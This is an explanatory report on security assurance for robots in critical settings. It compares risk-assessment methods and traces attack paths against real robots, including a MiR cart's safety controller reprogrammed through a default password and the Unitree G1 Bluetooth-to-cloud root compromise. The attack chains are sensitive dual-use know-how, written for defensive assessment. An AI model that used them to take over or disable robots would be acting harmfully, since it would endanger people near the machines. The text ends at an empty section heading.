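# Security assurance for robots in critical operations

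## What robots are made of, and how safety differs from security

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a program or a trained model to decide what to do, and moves in the physical world. Robots include welding arms in car plants, carts that carry linen through hospitals, surgical robots, humanoids and driverless cars. Security assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that the risk left after all precautions is acceptable, including the risk that someone tries to make the robot misbehave.

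Security assurance for robots draws on safety engineering and computer security, two disciplines that robotics combined rather late. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) dates the first human death caused by a robot to 1979, and one of the first peer-reviewed articles on robot security to 2016. In the years between, robot designers worried mostly about breakdowns and had little reason to worry about attackers, since few robots had outside connections.

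Robots are now connected and numerous. The usual count comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. IFR uses the international standards body ISO's definition of an industrial robot, a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, which in practice means mostly arms.

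For most other kinds of robot, the figures are less complete. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. It also reports sales of 8,400 surgical robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These figures cover one year's sales from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so they should not be added to the five million.

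A single robot fleet can be very large. Amazon runs more than a million robots in its warehouses and directs their traffic with a set of AI models called DeepFleet (Infobae, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*, 2026). Many of these robots work in areas closed to staff, though a newer model, Proteus, moves among people (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*, 2026). Alphabet's taxi company Waymo has roughly 4,000 driverless cars on public roads (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

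### One robot, from the scanner to the cloud

The Danish firm Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes low, flat, wheeled robots that carry loads between places such as a store room and an assembly line. Its *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) lists the main parts under the cover: a robot computer, a motor controller, 3D cameras, a separate safety controller, and heavy switches that remove torque from the motors.

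The robot first senses its surroundings. Laser scanners sweep a beam across the floor area and measure the distance to whatever reflects it, while the cameras detect things above or below the beam. The robot computer compares these readings with a stored map to work out where the robot is. A planner then chooses a route to the goal around the walls on the map, and a second planner, which covers only the area near the robot, steers around things the map does not show, such as a pallet or a person. The planners produce a desired speed and direction, which the motor controller converts into electric current to turn the wheels, correcting the current many times a second.

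A robot's computer is an ordinary computer, and its software is often ordinary too. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes the Robot Operating System (ROS), the most popular platform for building robot software. A ROS application consists of many small programs. For example, one program publishes camera images under a topic name, and any program that needs images subscribes to that topic. This makes robots much easier to build and extend, but it also means that a planning program acts on whatever arrives under the right name unless someone has added a check on the sender.

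No one can examine every possible behaviour of software like that, so safety engineers put a second, much simpler device beside it. On the MiR robots this is a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small, rugged computer that runs one short program repeatedly. It receives signals from safety-rated laser scanners and from the emergency stop. If an object comes too close, it cuts power to the motors, independently of the planner. The robot should therefore stop before it hits anyone, even if the planner is wrong or crashes.

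A robot also connects to systems outside its body. A worker gives it jobs from a tablet, perhaps over a wireless network that the robot provides. A fleet manager, the server that assigns tasks and maps to many robots, sends it orders and receives its reports. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the logistics institute that leads the technical work, explains a common interface for this traffic, which lets one fleet controller communicate with mobile robots of any make. The specification from the German car industry association VDA (2026) defines messages for orders, maps, zones and the state of the robot. Many robots also fetch updates from the manufacturer's cloud, and some fetch commands from it.

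Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for computers and networks that control physical processes, as distinct from office information technology (IT). A robot contains both. Zhu and colleagues put the parts that monitor and drive the mechanism in an OT layer and the networks, servers and cloud services in an IT layer, and argue that a weakness in the IT layer is a potential hazard in the OT layer. But office IT practices do not transfer easily to robots. In a comparison by Mayoral-Vilches, IT equipment lasts three to five years, receives patches often and can tolerate delays, while a robot lasts ten years or more and receives patches very rarely. The robot also has to be available around the clock, and for its safety-critical functions a late message is as bad as a lost one.

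### Faults and adversaries

Safety engineering begins with a loss, an outcome that the operator or the public cannot accept, such as a broken leg, a stopped hospital service or a batch of defective brakes in cars already on the road. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A loaded cart that will not stop for obstacles is a hazard even in an empty corridor, because somebody could step out of a doorway and be hit. Engineers work on the hazard because they can rarely control whether somebody steps into the cart's path.

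A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The emergency stop is a familiar example. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) also puts collision avoidance and overspeed avoidance under the safety system, in a different chapter from navigation. A safety function should bring the robot to a safe state, which is the condition the robot should enter when something is wrong. For the cart, that means standing still with no torque on the wheels. But standing still may be the worst response for a driverless car on a railway crossing or a surgical robot with an instrument inside a patient.

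Because every component eventually fails, engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves them unable to work when needed. The two common scales are performance level, which runs from a to e and comes from ISO 13849-1, and safety integrity level (SIL), which for machinery runs from 1 to 3 and comes from IEC 62061. Both depend on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, the structure of the circuit and the care taken over its design. Performance level d and SIL 2 both require a probability below 10⁻⁶ per hour; level e and SIL 3 require one below 10⁻⁷. For a robot that runs all 8,760 hours of the year, 10⁻⁶ per hour amounts to a little under 0.9% a year. A dangerous failure can hurt someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone finds and repairs the fault.

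Much of this reliability comes from duplication. Suppose two separate channels can each stop the motors, and on a given day each has a one in a thousand chance of having failed. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A shared cause of failure would make that chance higher, so safety engineers pay close attention to shared power supplies, shared wiring and anything else that could disable both channels at once.

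They also allow for people who do the wrong thing. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, list "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the additions to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. A worker who props open a gate is trying to finish the shift, not to harm the colleague behind it. Such misuse follows a pattern that designers can anticipate from experience.

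In the traditional distinction, as Mayoral-Vilches summarizes it, safety means that "nothing bad happens naturally" and security means that "nothing bad happens intentionally". Safety analysts may reasonably treat an accident as remote if it requires three unlikely events to coincide, but an attacker can cause all three and wait until the aisle is full. Similarly, two channels may fail independently through wear, but an intruder who can alter both can make them fail together. An attacker can also learn from a failed attempt and try again.

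A malfunction is an unintended failure. A compromise is a state in which someone unauthorised can influence what a robot or its supporting systems do. Manipulation means causing a robot to work against its operator's intent. It does not always require a compromise, since someone may fool a camera without touching any software. An intruder may also have access to fleet-management software for months without manipulating any robot.

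A MiR robot could pass its safety test and still be unsafe, as a demonstration described by Zhu and colleagues showed. Researchers altered the program in the robot's safety controller. They could reach the controller over the robot's own wireless network, and the manufacturer had left the default password in place. After the change, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same weakness also gave access to the emergency stop. Robots of this type carry up to 250 kg. The demonstration was an experiment, not an attack on a working site, but the robot was a commercial product.

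Suppose an inspector puts a test object in such a robot's path on Monday, and the robot stops and passes. On Tuesday, somebody alters the safety controller's program. Every relay and scanner is as reliable as before, but the calculated failure rate is correct only for the program the robot no longer runs. Staff might not notice the change, because it leaves navigation unaffected and is therefore hard to detect "before something happens", according to NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020). The robot would presumably keep steering around pallets. The difference would appear when a person stepped out too late for the planner to react, which is the situation the safety controller is meant to handle.

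The title of that NIST entry is a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known vulnerability by a year and a serial number. A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use to gain access or make the system do something undesirable. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021), the manufacturer's own notice, rates the severity of this one at 9.8 out of 10. An operator can use a CVE number to find out what to look for, but not to determine whether their own robot still has the flaw or whether anybody will ever exploit it.

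The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems grade security by how capable an attacker a system must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills, level 3 assumes one with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources. Unlike performance levels, security levels don't specify a probability of failure per hour, because nobody knows how often people will choose to attack. A performance level therefore can't be converted into a security level. Even a high performance level is no evidence of any security level, since a very reliable emergency stop may be protected by a password printed in a manual.

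### Who is responsible, and what assurance adds

Four parties share the work of keeping a robot safe and secure. The manufacturer designs the machine and its safety functions, supplies updates, and tells buyers about the risks that remain. The integrator, which may be a separate company or the buyer's own engineers, turns the bare robot into a working installation. It attaches a gripper or a shelf, defines the zones, connects the network and assesses the risks of the actual site. ISO 10218 has one part for manufacturers and another for integration. The operator is the factory, hospital or transport company that runs the robot. It trains staff, controls access, installs updates and decides when a robot must come out of service. The regulator sets the minimum requirements for the other three and can act against those who fall short.

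Machinery safety has long divided responsibility between designer and user. A report from the Finnish research centre VTT quotes the general standard ISO 12100, under which the designer should reduce risk through safe design, safeguards and information for use, and the user through working procedures, supervision, training and additional safeguards. Security fits this division less well. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that safety regulations did not require security measures. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does address cybersecurity, as Hartmann and colleagues show, but most robots now in use predate it.

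The password on the safety controller shows how a security duty can be missed when several parties are involved. Mobile Industrial Robots bought the controller from SICK and installed it in its robots with the default password unchanged. Since June 2020 the company has given each robot a unique password, and it asks owners of older robots to change theirs. Fixing the manufacturer's omission on an older robot therefore depends on somebody at the site having read the notice. Mayoral-Vilches complains that robot vendors shift the burden of security onto end users, and the complaint is fair for at least the older robots.

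An operation is critical when a robot's wrong or missing movement can cause a serious loss before people can step in or find a substitute. A cart that is a convenience when it carries linen may be critical when it carries blood for a patient in surgery. Each task, rather than each robot model, therefore has to be assessed for how bad the outcome could be and how long the site can manage without the robot.

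Protection consists of measures such as a changed password, a separate network or a safety controller. Assurance is the reasoned and checkable ground for believing that those measures are in place, work, and suffice for this use. Engineers set it out in a document called an assurance case. Suppose a hospital owns twelve of these carts, five of which left the factory before June 2020. If a technician changed all five passwords years ago, kept no record and has since left, the protection is there, but neither the hospital nor an inspector has any assurance of it. To get some, they would need the shipping date of each cart, proof that each old password no longer works, and a comparison of the program in each safety controller with the one that passed the test. They would also need reason to think they would notice if the program changed later.

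## Listing the losses before looking for weaknesses

Many assessors start by asking the people who run a site which outcomes would be unacceptable. They write those losses down, and only then look for ways the robots could cause them. If a hospital instead began by scanning its delivery carts for known flaws, it would get a long list and little help in choosing what to fix, because a weak password looks the same in a scan whether or not the cart's task is critical.

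For the carts, the list might have four entries: a cart injures somebody, a patient comes to harm because a delivery arrives late or at the wrong ward, a ward or a lift goes out of service, and medicines reach the wrong hands. The list is short because it leaves out causes, and it will probably still be right next year, when the known flaws and the likely attackers have changed. People who know nothing about software can also contribute to it. A senior nurse, for example, knows how long a patient can wait for blood, which few security engineers know.

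*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) gives a further reason to list losses first. A threat causes a loss only when the system is in a state the threat can exploit. Defenders have little control over who attacks them, but they can design the system to stay out of that state. On this view, a cart that ignores obstacles needs the same constraint whether the cause is a worn scanner or an intruder.

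One weakness of starting from losses is that nobody can prove the list is complete, and every later step will miss whatever it omits. Sometimes a flaw reveals a loss that nobody had considered. For example, an engineer may find that anyone on the guest network can watch a cart's camera, which leads the hospital to add loss of patients' privacy to its list. Operators should also fix known flaws, such as a cart's unchanged factory password, immediately rather than wait for the analysis.

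### Assuming that the attacker gets in

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), developed at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, rests on the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a critical network will get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the first of its four phases, in which engineers, operators and security staff agree on a threshold of damage and on the systems to examine. The team lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, and removes those that nobody could cause through a computer. It assumes the attacker has full access, every password, expert knowledge of the plant and ample equipment, so no one can dismiss an event as too difficult. It then scores the remaining events and takes the worst to senior management for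 approval.

The threshold for what counts as a loss needs care. One example from Freeman and colleagues is an outage in an electricity network that costs more than one million dollars to repair. If a robot operator copied that wording, the analysis would leave out an event that killed a visitor without interrupting operations.

In the second phase, the team gathers what an attacker would need to know about each chosen event, including drawings, manuals, access lists and supplier contracts. This collection would be very useful to an attacker, so the team needs a plan to protect it before collecting anything. In the third phase, the team takes the attacker's perspective and works out the access, action, timing and trigger for each device the attacker would have to manipulate. It also records what the attacker would need to obtain and the easiest place to get it, which may be a supplier's public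 website. Many attack routes pass through the same few points, so defenders can concentrate their effort there.

The last phase looks for a change that makes it impossible to cause the event through a computer alone. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank whose pump is run by a programmable controller. A separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power prevents an overflow whatever the controller does. They call this a protection, and they use "mitigations" for measures that detect an attack, contain it or speed up recovery. Gearing that limits a hospital cart to walking pace would be a protection against high-speed collisions. The MiR robot's safety controller would not count as a protection, since an intruder could reprogram it.

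CCE is the best of the four procedures here at finding physical fixes and at showing what an operator reveals through suppliers and published documents. It is also slow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) puts an engagement at nine to twelve months, with 6 to 12 staff whose combined time equals one or two full-time posts. They attend four to six site meetings of two or three days each, plus 8 to 12 video calls. The laboratory runs these engagements for organisations whose services are critical to national security. A hospital with twelve carts would be unlikely to qualify, but a company whose server sends updates to thousands of robots could reasonably apply the method on its own. The analysis leaves out losses below the threshold, and it may also miss manipulations that need no access to a computer, such as a printed pattern that fools a camera.

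### Commands that are wrong at the time

Young and Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), extends a technique that safety engineers already used. Analysts list the losses and the hazards that can lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the hospital, a dispatcher instructs the fleet manager, the fleet manager instructs the cart, the cart's computers command its motors, and reports travel back up the chain. Each command is called a control action, and it can be unsafe in four ways: the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it when it should, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too short or too long a time. Finally, the analysts look for what could cause an unsafe control action. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones that the original technique covers.

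The table applies the four questions to a hospital delivery cart, with the resulting loss in brackets.

| Control action | Given when it should not be | Not given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an obstacle | Cart halts in a lift doorway and blocks the lift (service stopped) | Cart drives into a person (injury) | Cart brakes only after contact (injury) | Cart moves off while the person is still in front (injury) |
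| Limit speed near people | Whole fleet crawls through empty corridors (late treatment) | Cart enters a crowded corridor at full speed (injury) | Cart slows only after a blind corner (injury) | Cart speeds up among visitors (injury) |
| Go to a ward | Cart takes blood to the wrong ward (late treatment) | Blood stays in the laboratory (late treatment) | Cart leaves before staff have loaded it (late treatment) | Cart gives up halfway and parks (late treatment) |
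| Unlock the compartment | Drawer opens with no nurse present (medicine lost) | Nurse cannot reach the medicine (late treatment) | Drawer opens before the cart arrives (medicine lost) | Drawer locks with a dose still inside (late treatment) |

Several of the listed losses can occur without a broken part or an intruder. If a cart stops in a lift doorway because someone is standing in front of it, its safety function is working correctly, but the cart still blocks the lift. A search for vulnerabilities would miss this loss because it doesn't result from one.

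The stop that ends too soon is an example of how the search for causes works. Every controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, and the cart moves off because its model wrongly shows a clear floor. Dirt on a scanner could cause this error by accident, and an intruder could cause it by altering a program. A nurse relying on an out-of-date tablet display could also restart the cart too soon by pressing "resume". All three causes lead to the requirement that the cart must not restart until a check independent of the scanner, the program and the tablet confirms that the space is empty. Of these causes, CCE would probably consider only the intruder.

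*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for neglecting problems that matter for security but not for safety, such as data confidentiality. It also says the method gives too little guidance on identifying information-security concepts. The criticism seems right, because although analysts can add stolen patient records to the list of losses, copying delivery records changes no command and so appears in no cell of the table.

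STPA-Sec needs a team with security, operations and domain experts, though it can start while the design is still a sketch. The work grows quickly with the number of commands. Four commands give 16 cells, and a fleet with fifty would give 200, all before the team starts looking for causes. The method also doesn't rank its findings. It suits robots that take orders from several people and programs at once, where a valid command at the wrong moment can do harm.

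### Attack paths in vehicles, zones in plants

For driverless cars, the usual procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Analysts first identify assets, meaning things whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters, and the damage that would follow if an asset lost one of those properties. For example, a braking command is an asset, and if its integrity is lost, one damage scenario is that the car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Analysts then describe the threat that could cause the damage, such as a forged command.

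Next the analysts rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage to road users, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They trace the paths an attacker could use to carry out the threat and rate how feasible each one is. The damage and feasibility ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

TARA describes individual attack paths into a product in more detail than the other three procedures. It also treats privacy as a harm in its own right, which addresses the complaint about STPA-Sec. A TARA takes more effort as the number of assets and paths grows, and a new attack technique can invalidate an old feasibility rating. The procedure suits a manufacturer that will sell the same design many times. But the manufacturer cannot know from the design alone that one customer's robots will share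 a corridor with emergency beds, so a TARA cannot replace an assessment of the site.

For factories and other plants, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part 3-2 of the IEC 62443 series, sets out seven steps. First, the site draws a boundary around the system and identifies every access point. Second, it initially assesses the worst that a compromise could do. According to ISA, the automation engineers' society that worked with IEC on the standard, this assessment also shows where to focus later effort. Third, the site divides the equipment into zones, which are groups with common security needs, and conduits, which are the grouped channels between zones. Safety-related equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices such as maintenance laptops, and anything that connects from outside should each be separate.

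If the worst case exceeds what the owner will tolerate, analysts assess each zone and conduit in detail. They list threats and vulnerabilities, then consequences and likelihood. They set a target security level, account for existing countermeasures, and add more if the remaining risk is too high. Finally, they write down the security requirements and get approval from the owner's management. So IEC puts losses first only in the initial assessment, and the detailed assessment begins with threats.

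The zone diagram works well for finding forgotten connections. It would have shown that the MiR robot's safety controller was reachable from the robot's own wireless network. It works much less well for finding harmful orders from legitimate sources, because an authenticated order that a fleet manager sends at the wrong moment still travels along an approved conduit between approved zones.

This work takes a lot of expert time. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, worked with 12 safety and security specialists on an IEC 62443 assessment of autonomous forestry machines. The study reports that many software teams have few or no security experts, and that practitioners struggle to tell whether an assessment is complete. The specialists saw some use for a language model as a second check for omissions. The study used Llama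 2 7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the specialists' doubts about its accuracy are limited evidence about newer tools.

The zone method is the natural choice for a site with many connected machines from different makers. Manufacturers that sell in Europe have a further reason to know it. In *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies*, Risto, Sethi and Katara (2025) expect the IEC 62443 series to form the basis of the standards equipment makers will use to show they comply with the EU's law on digital products.

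The hospital with twelve carts does not need all four procedures. It could agree on its losses with ward staff in an afternoon, work through the main commands with STPA-Sec, and use zones to check the connections. It should ask the manufacturer for a product-level threat analysis rather than attempt one itself. It could use only the last question from CCE, which is whether some physical change would rule out its worst loss.

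### Whether to add up unlike harms

Any of these procedures can leave a team with a dozen events that threaten different kinds of harm, and the team has to decide where to start. Freeman and colleagues use a weighted sum. The team grades each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria. In their example for an electricity company, the area affected (A), the duration (D) and the breadth of the attack (B) have weight 3. Confidence in the restored system (I) and safety (S) have weight 2, and cost (C) has weight 1. The score is a percentage of the maximum, 70 points:

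Score = 100 × (3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C) / 70

One example of the scoring is an accident at a new power plant, where a power interruption knocked out the control system and the oil pumps failed to start. The steam turbine ran down without lubrication, which cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The grades were 1 for area, 5 for duration, 3 for breadth, 3 for confidence, 1 for safety and 3 for cost. The resulting score was 38 points, or 54%.

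If a robot kills one person and does no other damage, the death gets the top grade for safety on the same scale, which gives 10 points, or 14%. A small power cut that lasts two days gets 9 points for duration and 3 for area, or 17%, so it ranks above the death. Raising the weight of safety to 3, the top of the usual range, gives the death 20% and the power cut 16%. But if the power cut lasts five days, it scores 24% with that weight and again ranks above the death.

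Freeman and colleagues could fairly reply that those weights suit electricity companies, that each organisation should choose its own, and that the score is only used to select events for further study. But events that score too low would then not be studied further. With the other weights unchanged, safety would need a weight above 12 for a death to outrank every possible combination of the other harms. A team using such a weight would be putting safety first and using the other harms only to break ties, and it could state that rule directly without calculating a score.

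An attack's severity can be scored by its worst loss instead of the sum of its losses. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) rates 14 kinds of attack on remotely operated four-legged robots along six dimensions: damage to the robot, harm to people, failure of the mission, damage to surrounding infrastructure, economic loss, and strategic loss such as stolen intelligence. The ratings run from low to critical and depend on whether the harm is reversible, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and how hard it is to detect. An attack's overall severity is its highest weighted rating, with harm to people weighted 1.5 times as heavily as purely economic or mission losses.

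The separate ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements. Taking over the robot's controls is rated critical on five dimensions and high on the sixth. Making an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset feel sick is rated high for both people and mission, but it does not affect the robot, so an assessor who looked only for damage to the robot would miss it.

The overall severity is less useful. Taking the highest rating would rank jamming the radio link equal with taking over the controls, even though jamming is critical only for the mission. The weight of 1.5 on human harm doesn't produce a definite ranking, because Sabouri gives the ratings as words, not numbers. If low to critical count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a high rating for human harm becomes 4.5 and ranks above a critical economic loss at 4. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, it becomes 6 and ranks below the economic loss at 8.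 The framework gives no reason to prefer either numbering.

Sabouri's comparison of commercial robots has a similar problem, though it scores the quality of their security rather than harm. Unitree's robots and the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics tie at 2.2 out of 10 when five aspects count equally. Unitree leads by 2.0 to 1.4 if authentication and firmware count double, and the Vision 60 leads by 3.0 to 1.8 if past vulnerabilities and the supply chain count double instead. Applying the stated weights to the published scores gives different results, 2.3 to 2.0 for Unitree and 2.6 to 2.0 for the Vision 60, but the leader still changes with the weights. Sabouri concludes that total scores can hide differences that matter in use.

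There is a reasonable case for adding weighted losses together. No budget covers everything, and a team that refuses to state how it trades one harm against another still makes the trade, but less openly. Governments put a money value on preventing a death when they choose between road schemes, but they derive these values in public, for small changes in risk spread over many people. A weight of 2 that a few engineers agreed on in a meeting, probably without the people at risk of injury, has no such basis.

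Harms can be added together when they share a unit and fall on the same party. IEC's example of an impact is a spill that leads to a $100,000 fine and $25,000 in clean-up costs, which can be added to give $125,000. A crushed hand and a late shipment can't be added this way because they have no common unit, and the injury falls on the worker and the delay on the company.

It is better to give each loss its own column and limit, and to agree on the limits before anyone grades an event. For the carts, the limits might be any injury that needs treatment, blood delivered more than ten minutes late, a ward closed for over an hour, and any missing controlled drug. An event that exceeds one limit goes forward for analysis, whatever its grades in the other columns. A sum can still decide the order of work among the remaining events. Separate columns also make side effects visible. Slower gearing would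 reduce injuries but delay the blood, and those changes could cancel out in a single total.

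## Tracing how an attacker's influence reaches the motors

Once the hospital has agreed on which losses to prevent, it can take one, such as a cart hitting a visitor, and work out whether an attacker could cause it. An attack path is the sequence of steps from the attacker's first access to that physical effect. By drawing the path, the hospital can separate the steps researchers have demonstrated from those it is only assuming, and see where a single change would stop the attack.

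Starting at the motors and working backwards is usually easiest. The cart hits the visitor because its motor controller receives a speed command that keeps the wheels turning. The analyst then asks which programs can send that command, which computers they run on, and who can alter them or feed them false data. This continues until the analyst reaches something an outsider can touch, such as a radio, a login page, a supplier's update or the wall in front of the camera. Starting from the radio would produce many more paths to follow, most of which lead only to minor harms, such as a stolen battery reading.

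*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, describes a robot as a chain of modules, which is a good template for the drawing. The table gives the chain in slightly simplified notation and applies it to the hospital cart. In the formulas, s is the state of the surroundings, u is the instruction, and x is the robot's position and posture.

| Module | Formula | On the cart | How an attacker could interfere |
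|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | o = P(s) | Scanners and cameras turn the corridor into a set of obstacles, o | Put something misleading in view |
| Planning | p = G(u, o) | "Take blood to ward 4" becomes a route, p | Forge the order, or tamper with the planner before delivery |
| Policy | a = Π(o, p) | The cart picks its next move, a, around a trolley | Alter the messages that carry the plan |
| Motion control | c = K(a, x) | The move becomes wheel speeds, c | Take over the computer and write the speeds directly |
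| Execution | x′ = E(x, c) | The motors turn and the cart reaches a new position, x′ | Tamper with the drives or their wiring |

An intruder who can set the wheel speeds directly does not need to deceive the planner, however good the planner is. An attacker who can only hold up a sign to the camera has to get a false observation through every later module, and any of them may happen to correct it. Software takeovers and camera manipulation therefore need separate treatment, even when they lead to the same collision.

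*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a robot into four layers: cloud and data, decision software, system software, and physical parts. The cloud connects to the decision software through remote interfaces and update channels. The decision software connects to the system software through messages such as those of ROS, and the system software connects to the motors through device drivers and wiring. If a drawing shows a path from a cloud account to a wheel without naming these crossings between layers, it is missing a step.

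### What counts as evidence for a link

A severity score can leave out the conditions an attack depends on. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a flaw, scored 9.8 out of 10, in factory robots from the Danish maker Universal Robots. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the robot's controller without logging in, but only if someone has switched on a particular service and the attacker can reach it over the network. The manufacturer says its robots are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet.

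A factory can settle all of this in a morning by checking whether the service is turned on in the settings, whether an office computer can reach it, and which software version is installed, since version 5.25.1 contains the fix. The results show whether the alarming number applies to that site. They also matter more than the article's headline about malware targeting industrial robots, but the article itself says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

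The last link, from controlling a computer to moving the machine, needs its own evidence. The best recent example is in Xakep's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), which reports that the researcher Andreas Makris remotely drove another person's Yarbo robot lawnmower at a reporter from The Verge, who was lying in front of it. Every Yarbo robot had the same administrator password, and owners could not turn off the maker's remote access. Makris also says that a remote operator can release the mower after someone has pressed its emergency stop, an attack that needs a separate assessment. The demonstration was staged, but it used a consumer product and leaves little doubt that remote access allowed him to move the machine.

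For each link in the path, an assessor can record whether someone has seen it work on the site's own robot, reproduced it on the same model and version, inferred it from the program code without testing it, or only assumed it. The whole path should get the grade of its worst-supported link. This strict rule should not delay easy repairs. If the only doubt is whether an intruder would find the robot's Wi-Fi password, changing the password is quicker than finding out.

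### A humanoid taken over from the same room

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a set of findings about the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), a G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs around 90 pounds (41 kg). Research laboratories and universities are typical buyers.

The path began with a feature that lets an owner set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robot answered the opening setup message from any nearby device, even one the owner had not paired. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes this as missing authentication for a critical function. By itself, the answer was of little use to a stranger because it contained an encrypted secret key that only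 Unitree could decrypt.

The design failed at Unitree's cloud service, which decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a Unitree account. The service checked that the account was valid but not that its holder owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). With the key, Laflamme could use restricted setup functions and make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. A memory error in the setup software then gave him complete control of the robot's Locomotion PC. This computer runs the motors, camera and speakers, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

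Laflamme also found a shorter path for someone already on the robot's local network. It goes through a flaw in the robot's chat service and needs no login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates that flaw 8.7 out of 10. The two paths meet at the same computer:

- Nearby radio → key from the cloud → protected setup functions → memory error → Locomotion PC → motors
- Local network → chat-service flaw → Locomotion PC → motors

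There is strong evidence that an attacker's influence can reach the Locomotion PC. Xakep reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware (the robot's built-in software) between versions 1.4.5 and 1.5.2. But The Hacker News notes that the research does not establish whether version 1.5.1.1 is affected, and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in Unitree's other robots. Paganini claims that an attacker can access any G1 within Bluetooth range, which is more than Laflamme's tests can support.

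Paganini quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do, which includes tampering with the robot's movement and switching off collision detection. The list is plausible, since the computer he controlled runs the motors. An assessor should still mark the step from the computer to an injury as inferred until someone has tried it on a robot in the same configuration, with a dummy in place of a person.

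Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The fix took effect for every robot at once, and owners did not have to do anything. It stops a stranger with an ordinary account, but not someone who obtained the key earlier or who gets into the account linked to that robot. It also does not block the path through the local network.

Fixing the chat service would probably achieve more than fixing the wireless vulnerability. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack used the chat-service flaw to get information it needed to exploit the memory error, so correcting that flaw should close the local path and also disrupt the known version of the wireless attack. Someone assessing the two vulnerabilities separately would probably fix the wireless one first because it sounds worse.

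It is less certain whether owners have that repair. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version with confirmed fixes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this himself. A laboratory with a G1 EDU should install the new version and ask Unitree, or a tester, to confirm that both paths are closed.

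Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. He tried this on only two robots in one room, which is far too little to estimate how quickly the attack would spread through a warehouse.

In September 2025, before the G1 findings, researchers including Makris published UniPwn, an attack on the same Bluetooth setup feature in several Unitree models. The encryption keys were then written into the software, and Makris had already posted them online, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. By 2026 an attacker needed a key for the particular robot, which was a real improvement, but the weak point was now the service that protected the keys.

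### When a patch is unlikely or missing

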